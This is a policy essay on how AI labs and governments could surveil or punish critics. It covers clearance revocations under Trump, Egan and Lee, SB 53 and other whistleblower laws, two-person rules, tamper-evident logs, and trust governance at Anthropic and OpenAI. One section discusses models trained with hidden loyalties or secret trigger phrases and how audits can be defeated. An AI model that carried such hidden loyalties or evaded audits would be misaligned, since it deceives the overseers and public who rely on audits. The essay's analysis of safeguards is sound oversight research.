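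Independent reviewers also need the power to stop monitoring. The Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping, used the monitoring software Spector 360 on staff who had allegedly disagreed with its chairman, according to the House Oversight Committee. The commission's inspector general warned managers that the software might violate federal privacy rules and asked them to stop using it, but they continued.

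## Security clearances as a political weapon, 2018 to 2026

The American government can remove a critic who holds a security clearance by withdrawing the clearance, without having to monitor them. Courts will rarely examine its reasons. Since 2018, President Donald Trump has used this power against former officials, law firms, a cybersecurity company and a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. If AI labs come to depend on government clearances, a president could also use this power against their staff.

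### What the Supreme Court decided in Egan

Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Navy submarine facility in Bremerton, Washington, lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. The Navy had first told him its reasons and let him reply. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could not review the Navy's reasons (Blackmun, 1988). The board could check only whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

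The majority in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone might behave under pressure, and that outsiders are badly placed to second-guess it. Wrongly granting a clearance can also harm the country far more than wrongly refusing one harms the person who loses a job. Justice White, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the civil service laws already protected secrets without denying employees a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal.

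*Egan* concerned the powers Congress had given to one board. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that the justices strayed from that question into remarks about presidential power, and that officials cite those remarks to claim broad and even unchecked authority. A few months after *Egan*, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a gay man whom the CIA had dismissed bring constitutional claims. Lower courts have therefore had to decide which complaints about clearances they can hear, and the federal courts in Washington, D.C., have set most of the rules.

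| Case | What the person complained about | Could the court hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Greenberg* (1993) | Questions in the vetting process that allegedly invaded employees' privacy and made them incriminate themselves | Yes |
| *Rattigan* (2012) | Colleagues who allegedly gave the FBI's security staff information they knew was false | Yes |
| *Lee* (2024) | The reasons for revoking one FBI employee's clearance | No, even though he raised constitutional claims |
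| *Zaid* (2025) | A revocation with no individual assessment at all | Yes, but the government has appealed |

In *Lee*, the FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. The D.C. Circuit held that disputes over clearances raise political questions, which judges leave to the other branches, "at least absent congressional action to restrict executive discretion" (Katsas 2024). Innocent people often fail polygraphs, so the evidence against Lee may have been poor, but no judge could weigh it. An essay in the Stanford symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* argues that *Lee* closes the route to judicial review that *Egan* and *Webster* had left open.

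The Seventh Circuit took a similar view in April 2026, when it rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that his clearance had stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

### The rules against retaliation

Two rules forbid agencies from using security clearances to punish whistleblowers. President Obama issued the first, Presidential Policy Directive 19, in October 2012, and Congress enacted a similar protection in 2014 (50 U.S.C. § 3341(j)). Both rules cover people who report wrongdoing to a supervisor, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not people who go to a newspaper.

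A whistleblower complains first inside the agency, and can then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general. If the panel finds retaliation, it can recommend that the agency restore the clearance, but the agency head decides. Under the law, reviewers must give "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat, and the employee cannot go to court afterwards. The president can rewrite the directive, and Trump's mass dismissal of inspectors general in 2025 makes the panel look less independent. Both the law and the directive are directed at agencies, so it is unclear whether they restrain a president who orders a revocation himself.

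Whistleblowers seem to win retaliation complaints very rarely. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 on an unfinished review of 190 such complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found in favour of one whistleblower, after 742 days. Not all of the other 189 complaints involved clearances, and some must have been unfounded, since an employee who expects to be dismissed has a reason to claim retaliation. But an honest process would very probably have upheld more than one.

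The president does not need a clearance, because access to secrets comes with the office. He can also give other people access or take it away. In 2019 Tricia Newbold, who worked in the White House personnel security office, told a House committee that her superiors had overruled 25 recommendations to deny clearances. *The New York Times* reported that Trump had ordered a top-secret clearance for his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, despite officials' concerns. A president can therefore use the discretion that *Egan* protects to help his friends as well as to hurt his critics.

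### Brennan, the laptop letter and the lists of 2025

| Date | Who lost access | The administration's reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | John Brennan, a former CIA director | "Erratic" conduct and false statements |
| 20 January 2025 | 49 signatories of a 2020 letter, and former national security adviser John Bolton | Interfering in an election, and in Bolton's case publishing secrets in a memoir |
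| March and April 2025 | Lawyers at several large firms | The firms' clients, former colleagues and diversity policies |
| 22 March 2025 | Mark Zaid and 14 others, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris | Access was "no longer in the national interest" |
| 9 April 2025 | Chris Krebs, and staff at his employer SentinelOne | Censorship, and denying that the 2020 election was stolen |
| 19 August 2025 | 37 current and former officials | Politicising or leaking intelligence |

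Brennan had called Trump's behaviour at a meeting with Vladimir Putin treasonous. On the day the White House announced that it was revoking Brennan's clearance, Trump told *The Wall Street Journal* that Brennan was one of the people behind the investigation of his campaign's links with Russia, and that "something had to be done". His remarks are unusually direct evidence of a motive other than protecting secrets. According to *The New York Times*, the White House never completed the paperwork, so the announcement may have been the only punishment.

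The letter of October 2020 concerned emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. Fifty-one former intelligence officials wrote that the emails' appearance had the "earmarks of a Russian information operation", but said they had no evidence of Russian involvement. The laptop was genuine, and prosecutors used it as evidence against Hunter Biden in 2024. House Republicans later found that at least two signatories were CIA contractors at the time. One was David Buckley, the former inspector general who had investigated the CIA's search of Senate computers.

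The signatories' bad judgement about a news story was poor evidence that they would give away secrets. Trump's anger was still understandable, because they had used their old titles to influence voters and had been wrong. There is also a fair general argument against letting them keep their clearances. Former officials keep clearances mainly so that their successors can consult them, and a president need not consult people he distrusts.

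That argument does not apply to people who need a clearance for their work. The August 2025 list of 37 people included Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's chief data scientist and one of the government's leading AI specialists. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced the revocations without publishing evidence against each person. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that her list also named an undercover CIA officer, so a measure meant to protect secrets may have revealed the officer's identity. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* calls such revocations "a favored retributive tactic" of Trump's second term.

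These orders state their reasons much more openly than OpenAI's guarded statements about the researchers it dismissed. Several cite the target's speech, clients or past investigations, which makes it much easier to tell why the president acted.

### Krebs and SentinelOne

Chris Krebs ran the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him in 2020 for saying that year's election had been secure. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered an investigation of him. He also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, whether or not they had said anything about the election. In another order that day, Trump took similar measures against Miles Taylor, a former official who had criticised him anonymously, and against colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania.

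SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it did not expect much effect on its business. Krebs still resigned a week later, saying he needed to fight the case full time. His departure helped the company, whether or not it wanted him to leave. When Reuters asked 33 American cybersecurity firms about the order, only one would comment. Many of them sell to the government, and they had just seen the order penalize a company for employing a critic.

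### Loyalty questions at the FBI

In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the FBI had asked some senior employees during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. The bureau had been looking for leakers, and it can reasonably ask employees whether they gave secrets to a reporter, but asking whether they have criticised the director tests their loyalty. Michael Feinberg, a senior agent in Virginia, said he resigned after his superior told him to expect a demotion and a polygraph about his friendship with Peter Strzok, an agent the FBI had dismissed over text messages attacking Trump.

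Under *Lee*, an agent who fails such a test and loses a clearance probably cannot get a court to consider whether the decision was fair. Under *Greenberg*, the agent might still get a court to hear the case by arguing that the question itself was unconstitutional.

The FBI also asked about political opinions when Biden was president. Empower Oversight, a group that represents whistleblowers, published forms from a 2022 clearance inquiry in which investigators asked an employee's colleagues whether he had voiced support for Trump or objected to COVID-19 vaccination. Another employee, Marcus Allen, lost his clearance after he sent colleagues material questioning the official account of the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The FBI said this raised doubts about his allegiance to the United States, but it restored his clearance in 2024 and gave him 27 months' back pay. Allen's case shows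 that the ordinary appeal process can correct a decision, but most families can't go more than two years without a salary while they wait.

In May 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the department's rules did not give employees with long-suspended clearances the legally required chance to complain of retaliation. An agency can do a lot of damage by suspending a clearance, because it never has to prove anything or reach a final decision.

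Similar complaints go back decades. In 1989, under George H. W. Bush, the Pentagon analyst Richard Barlow objected that officials were misleading Congress about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Pentagon fired him and suspended his clearances, which it later restored. In 2021, Biden ended Trump's access to intelligence briefings, citing "erratic behavior", although former presidents receive those briefings as a courtesy and don't need a clearance for them. Trump has used his power over clearances much more broadly and publicly since 2025 than officials did in these examples, but officials of both parties have faced credible accusations of abusing that power.

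### The law firms

Trump's orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey suspended security clearances. They also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Perkins Coie had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who led the Russia investigation.

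All four firms sued, and between 2 May and 27 June 2025 four district judges ruled against the orders. They found that Trump had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the firms for the clients they represented and the people they employed. Nine other firms made deals with the White House, promising free legal work worth $940 million in total. Trump had already issued an order against one of them, Paul Weiss, which he withdrew. The other eight made their deals under the threat of an order.

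### Mark Zaid's clearance

Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades. He represented the intelligence officer whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment, in 2019. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" at a rally and later suggested suing him for treason. In February 2025 Zaid sued on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the Capitol attack. Four days later a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance, and Trump revoked it in March. Gabbard agreed in an interview that the recent revocations had been "fun".

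On 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore Zaid's access while the case continues. The ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), first explains why a court could hear the case. Agencies admitted that they had revoked the clearance without any of their usual procedures, so Zaid was asking the judge to decide only whether the government could refuse him the assessment that others get, not whether he was trustworthy. Trump's memorandum referred to the "national interest", a phrase that could cover almost anything, and did not mention national security.

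Ali then found that Zaid would probably win on three grounds.

- **Free speech.** Representing whistleblowers is protected activity, and on the evidence so far it was the only reason for the revocation.
- **Due process.** The government had damaged both his career and his reputation without giving him a chance to respond. Losing a clearance does not by itself imply disloyalty, but officials had publicly accused him of abusing the public's trust.
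- **The right to a lawyer.** Zaid's clients could no longer use the lawyer they had chosen on classified matters. One agency refused him access to a whistleblower complaint that he had helped to write.

An important part of the harm falls on Zaid's clients. To report a classified programme lawfully, an intelligence officer needs advice from a lawyer cleared to hear about it. Few lawyers specialise in this work, so a president who can revoke their clearances one at a time can weaken whistleblower protection without retaliating against any whistleblower.

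### The appeals

The government told the court in January 2026 that it would obey Ali's order while it appealed, but that intelligence agencies might try to revoke the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. On 2 March the Justice Department said it would drop its appeals in the law firm cases, then changed its mind, and the court let the appeals continue.

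Three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard both matters on 14 May 2026. The law firm argument was scheduled for 40 minutes but lasted about two hours, much of it on clearances, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had filed a brief in the case. Abhishek Kambli, for the government, said that courts could not review a clearance order even if it targeted all Catholics or all Asians (Curriden, 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the claim also covered someone who lost a clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe.

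Paul Clement, representing the firms, replied that Trump had skipped the 13-step analysis that agencies normally carry out. Judge Neomi Rao asked Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, what would happen if a president cancelled the orders that set out the usual procedures and then made an individual decision himself. Lowell answered that a president was still bound by the Constitution, but Rao read the precedents as barring courts from reviewing the substance of any revocation, according to Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'*.

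Both appeals apparently remained undecided in late 2026. The clearance rulings are probably the most vulnerable part of the firms' victory, because *Egan* applies to clearance decisions but not to bans on lawyers entering federal buildings.

Rao's question also points to a weakness that would remain if Zaid won. Current law is much better at stopping open retaliation than at stopping a well-prepared pretext. Zaid could sue because Trump insulted him in public and ignored the procedures. A more careful president could ask an agency to open an ordinary review, let it find an unpaid debt or an undisclosed foreign friend, and say nothing to the press. *Lee* would then prevent a court from asking about the motive.

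Courts are more willing to make agencies follow their own rules. In 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit panel required the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to allow appeals by officers they had dismissed over diversity assignments. The government asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

### Clearances for AI lab staff

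AI lab employees generally need a clearance only if they work with classified government information. Gekker and colleagues want vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, and they want the government to share classified threat intelligence with the labs. They argue that labs face attacks by states that no company can handle alone. A lab can check an applicant's degree, but it cannot search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has tried to recruit them. A warning about a particular spy is also of little use if nobody at the lab is cleared to read it.

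If the government always followed its own clearance procedures, many lab employees would be safer under them than under a company's private judgement. Under Eisenhower's 1960 order, defence contractors' employees can normally get written reasons and a hearing, a right that the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 did not have. But clearances are normally open only to American citizens, so a broad requirement would exclude a large share of the field's researchers.

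No general clearance requirement for lab staff exists yet, but the government is becoming more involved in protecting AI. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) summarises the memorandum and does not mention staff vetting. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October Trump announced a force led by Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. That summary does not mention vetting either. But Clayton's office already sets clearance policy for the whole government, and his predecessor announced the August 2025 revocations as director. Clayton would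 need no new powers over personnel to revoke the clearances of lab employees who hold them.

A president's leverage over a lab would depend on how many of its jobs required a clearance. Losing fewer than ten clearances had little effect on SentinelOne. If everyone who worked on a lab's model weights needed a clearance, a president could stop its research within a day by suspending all of them, and the lab's leaders would go to great lengths to avoid that.

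The government could also act against one person. Suppose a researcher tells Congress that a model built for the government has a hidden loyalty to the president. The government could end their access by withdrawing their clearance, and the lab could then say truthfully that it had no work for them, much as William Greene's employer did in 1953. Losing the clearance would also keep the researcher out of every other lab that requires one, which dismissal by a single employer would not do.

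Clearances could also be used against a lab's leaders. A company with classified contracts needs its own clearance, and Pentagon rules require its senior manager to hold one personally. Revoking that person's clearance could force the company to choose between its chief executive and its government work. This would provide a check on a chief executive who was misusing AI, and very few insider threat controls apply to people that senior. It would also let a president remove a chief executive who refused to help him misuse AI.

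Managers could also use the clearance system against their own staff. Contractors must report adverse information about cleared employees to the government, so a company could pass on its suspicions about a researcher it found troublesome and let officials end the researcher's access. The researcher might be able to rely on *Rattigan* if the company knew the report was false, but a selective report of true facts would be much harder to challenge.

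The government already has other ways to exclude an AI company on security grounds. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. That September a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude the models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic lost military business after refusing two uses of its AI, though the Pentagon has a serious argument that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. A lab whose whole staff needed clearances would have far more to lose by refusing.

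Congress could limit this power before labs depend on clearances. The majority in *Egan* deferred to the executive "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and *Lee* also left room for Congress to act. The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed* notes that a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan made a law on government secrecy its first recommendation in the 1990s. A law for AI labs could name the jobs that need vetting, require an individual assessment and let a judge hear claims of retaliation. The government would probably challenge the role for judges, since it told the appeals court in Zaid's case that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive, according to Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026).

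## Checks on employee monitoring at AI developers today

American law does little to stop an AI lab from reading what its employees write on company systems. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, but nothing comparable restricts software that reads staff messages. The more useful limits are on what a lab does with the information. Whistleblower laws prohibit employers from punishing people for reporting certain problems to certain recipients, and California has had such a law for AI developers since January 2026.

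### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained or are training a "frontier model", which the law defines by the computing power used to train it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about following it.

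The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law gives employees two levels of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53 itself. If the company has broken no law, only "covered employees" are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk. These are employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people outside the safety teams qualify. An engineer who maintains the access logs would be among the first to notice tampering, but might not be a covered employee.

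A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). Many of the abuses that worry Forethought would therefore not qualify. For example, a model that secretly serves the chief executive has not evaded its developer's control, and he could use it to spy on directors or rivals without causing any deaths or injuries.

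According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company may withhold it from that person but is not required to. A stricter version of this rule might have prevented what happened at Hewlett-Packard, where two investigators' objections went straight to the lawyer running the operation they objected to. The channel also provides little anonymity if an employee writes the report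 on a laptop that records every keystroke.

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule works well for dismissals with mixed motives, because the company has the personnel files and must show how it treated others who broke the same rule. A court can also order temporary relief during the case and make the company pay the employee's legal costs.

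Late amendments weakened the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the amendments narrowed who qualifies and removed safeguards that critics had wanted. An earlier draft covered contractors as well as employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. But that draft required a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the final threshold of 50 is easier to meet.

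### The EU's rules and a bill in Congress

The European Union's protection is broader. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders who learn of a breach through their work. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. People can report to their employer or go straight to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. Whistleblowers may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation. An employer that then punishes them has to prove it had another reason.

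However, the directive covers breaches of EU law, and a new danger may not involve one. It also depends on national employment laws, so it is most useful to people who work in an EU country. A researcher with a California contract could report to the AI Office but would probably have to fight a dismissal under California law.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give American employees a federal remedy for retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had also pursued the FDA over its monitoring of scientists, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), it would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign states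 or others steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. The protection would cover reports to government officials or managers, but not to the media or watchdog groups. Employees who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and then to a federal court, and could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights.

The "substantial and specific" standard already applies to federal employees, and Illinois applies a similar one to all employees in the state. The proposed law would not pay whistleblowers, whereas the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since its programme began, according to Bullock and Arnold. A researcher who may lose millions of dollars in shares by speaking up would need a very large award to break even.

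In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. But President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation in late September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Any of these proposals that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

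### A researcher talks to an evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that her lab's monitoring system no longer records when the chief executive and two deputies open the model weights. She tells an outside evaluator the lab has hired to test its next model. The lab fires her for leaking.

| Law | If she tells the evaluator | If she tells a public authority instead |
|---|---|---|
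| SB 53 | No protection | Protection if the exemption breaks the lab's published framework, otherwise doubtful |
| California's general whistleblower law | No protection | Protection only if she reasonably suspects a violation of some law |
| EU directive | Normally no protection | Probably protection, if she works in the EU and the exemption breaches the AI Act's security duties |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | No protection | Probably protection, because unrecorded access is a security weakness |

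None of the four laws protects the researcher for telling an evaluator, even though an evaluator may understand the problem better than any official. There is a good reason to limit the recipients. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could get its competitors' secrets by hiring their staff. Similarly, since 2016 federal trade secret law has given people immunity for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher's safest first step would therefore be to see a lawyer.

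Lawmakers could also protect disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators, provided the evaluators keep the information confidential and pass serious matters to a regulator. A researcher would then be protected when talking to someone the lab already trusts with sensitive information.

If an employee reports her lab to California's attorney general, her case depends heavily on what the lab has published. Suppose its framework promises to log all access to unreleased weights, but its leaders have exempted themselves from logging. The promise may then be false, which would give her a violation to report. She would have much less to report if the framework were vaguer. California's law therefore gives labs a reason to promise as little as they can.

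She would have a much easier case under the proposed federal law. She would not have to accuse her employer of planning anything, because an unlogged account is dangerous whoever uses it: a thief could take over the chief executive's account. She would still have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Sayidali and colleagues include the case in a pattern of silencing, but note that almost nobody can prove retaliation.

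### The exit contracts of 2024

Employees can also sign away their freedom to speak. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose shares they had already earned. The terms would have barred them for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million.

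OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and dropped them from future contracts. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had let it propose those contracts. SB 53 now bars AI developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects, but it does not stop a lab from paying a former employee not to criticise the lab to a newspaper.

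Some companies have published rules for reporting concerns. In October 2024, OpenAI released its Raising Concerns Policy, which describes its internal channels and tells staff that they may go to government agencies. That same month, Anthropic updated its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to include an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy. It also said it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns. Publishing a policy helps because employees and journalists can compare it with what the company does. But the researcher in the example would still depend on the executives she had exposed to keep their promise.

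### Two-person control and logs that leaders cannot rewrite

Whistleblower laws help only after someone has noticed a problem and taken the risk of reporting it. Forethought and others have proposed controls that would make it harder for leaders to misuse AI in the first place.

One safeguard is a two-person rule for copying model weights, like the one for nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its weights and that it limited how fast data could leave its systems. It also said that its security standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, a group that would include many of the people best placed to get round the rule. In 2024, OpenAI described a similar rule requiring several people's approval. In these descriptions, neither company said whether the rule applies to its chief executive.

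The simplest way to disable a two-person rule is to change the list of approvers, so changing the list must also take two people. The second person needs some independence. If both approvers report to the chief executive, who can ask them to approve, they may lose their jobs if they refuse. A lab could require one approver to come from a team that a board committee appoints and that only the committee can dismiss.

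The rule should also require two people to approve changes to important training runs, because a leader who wants a secretly loyal model can add training data that changes how the model behaves, without copying the weights. This would slow researchers down, since they change these runs constantly. A lab could limit the delay by letting most changes through and having a second person examine them before the model is released.

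A log that leaders cannot rewrite would help that person. It works like this:

1. The system records an action, such as someone opening a file of weights.
2. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from that entry and the previous entry's code.
3. It sends the latest code to somebody outside the company every hour.

If a leader later alters an old entry, every code after it changes and no longer matches the outsider's copies. The outsider needs to see only the codes, so this reveals no secrets. Web browsers already use similar public logs to detect fraudulent website certificates.

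These logs stop leaders from altering past records, but not from switching off recording for their own accounts, as in the example. The system must therefore log every change to its own settings, and someone independent must be able to read those entries. No frontier developer has publicly described giving an outsider this role. Independent review of these entries would be one of the cheapest measures to adopt, and it would also protect leaders from false accusations.

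### Audits for hidden loyalties

Even with perfect logs, an auditor might want to examine the model itself for a hidden loyalty. In 2025, researchers led by Anthropic tested whether this was possible by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

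This result is encouraging but limited, because the objective was fairly harmless, the model was weaker than today's, and nobody was trying hard to defeat the auditors. A determined leader could train a model to show its loyalty only after a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase could ask millions of questions without seeing anything wrong. Research published in 2024 found that ordinary safety training often fails to remove this kind of hidden behaviour.

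The experiment gives a practical reason to let auditors see training data and weights. It also shows how a company could make an audit ineffective without formally refusing it, by giving auditors only a chat window. The company could also alter the model after the audit, unless somebody checks that the weights in use are the ones the auditor examined. Anthropic and some other labs already investigate their new models for hidden goals, but an audit by people who work for a lab's leaders cannot offer much reassurance about those leaders.

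### Outside assessors and reports to regulators

Outside assessors are more independent, provided the company cannot shut them out after an unwelcome report. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports that on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator. Koch's job is supporting AI whistleblowers, and he takes the researchers' side. But whoever was right about them, he is correct that under a voluntary system the company decides what an evaluator sees and which of its staff may explain it.

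To guarantee access, the company would have to agree in advance which systems the assessor could inspect and for how long. The terms would also let the assessor interview staff without a manager present and publish its main findings after a short period for removing secrets. The company could not end the contract early without telling a regulator why. Employees should also have a written list of what they may share, so that an honest mistake does not look like a leak.

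The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides a partial check. Labs that sign it agree to let qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. The evaluators mainly test the models, so they might never ask about executives' access.

Signatories must also say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and describe their protections to the AI Office. This is the closest thing to a confidential report on insider defences that developers have adopted. Large developers also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

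A regulator would learn more if it also asked who was exempt from each control. The lab could report how many accounts were not logged, how senior their owners were and who approved each exemption. It should also report how many investigations it opened, how many involved people who had raised safety objections and how many led to dismissals. Comparing these figures across several labs could reveal one that investigated its critics unusually often. A lab could still lie to the regulator, but that would usually be a more serious offence than issuing a misleading press statement, and whoever compiled the figures would have to cooperate.

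### Anthropic's trust and founder share

The chief executive is usually the last person who can approve an exemption, so somebody must be able to dismiss them. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) draws on the company's stock-market filing to describe Anthropic's unusual arrangement for this, in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so they have less reason than most directors to protect the share price.

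The seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company of their own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except those board seats, and public shareholders have almost no control. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the special vote. The special vote ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

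If Anthropic's chief executive exempted himself from logging and refused to reverse the decision, the directors elected by the trust could outvote the rest of the board and dismiss him. The founders could not simply replace those directors. On paper, this check is much stronger than the one at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore choose the board that supervises him.

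The trust still has weaknesses. Trustees and directors depend largely on management for information, so they might never hear of the exemption. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules behind it can be changed. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If a rule like that still applies, the founders' 50.1% would give them much of the majority they needed.

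The directors would also need the staff to accept their decision. OpenAI's staff did not accept Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, and the board had to reverse it. Anthropic's trust has not faced a comparable public test. Its directors would have a better chance of winning over the staff if they could quickly publish a clear reason, such as a log showing that the chief executive had switched off his own monitoring.

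OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But when this arrangement took effect in October 2025, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves.

### Monitoring with AI

AI makes all of these checks more urgent because it removes one of the practical limits on surveillance, the time it takes people to read what is collected. The FDA's contractors had to go through screenshots by hand. If 5,000 employees each wrote 200 messages a day, and a person needed ten seconds to read each one, reading them all would take about 350 people working eight-hour days.

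5,000 × 200 = 1,000,000 messages a day

1,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 2,800 hours, or about 350 full-time readers

An AI model would have to process perhaps 150 million tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $150, and a lab running its own model could pay less. These figures are illustrative, but a frontier lab could easily afford even a hundred times as much.

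A security team could also go beyond word searches and ask the model which employees had become unhappy with management, who influenced whom, or who seemed likely to contact a regulator. California's general whistleblower law bars employers from retaliating because they believe someone may report a violation, so acting on such a prediction could be illegal. But the employee would have to know about the prediction to challenge it. A lab should keep a permanent record of every question its investigators ask the monitoring system and let someone independent read it, so that an investigator who asked who had emailed a senator's office would leave evidence.

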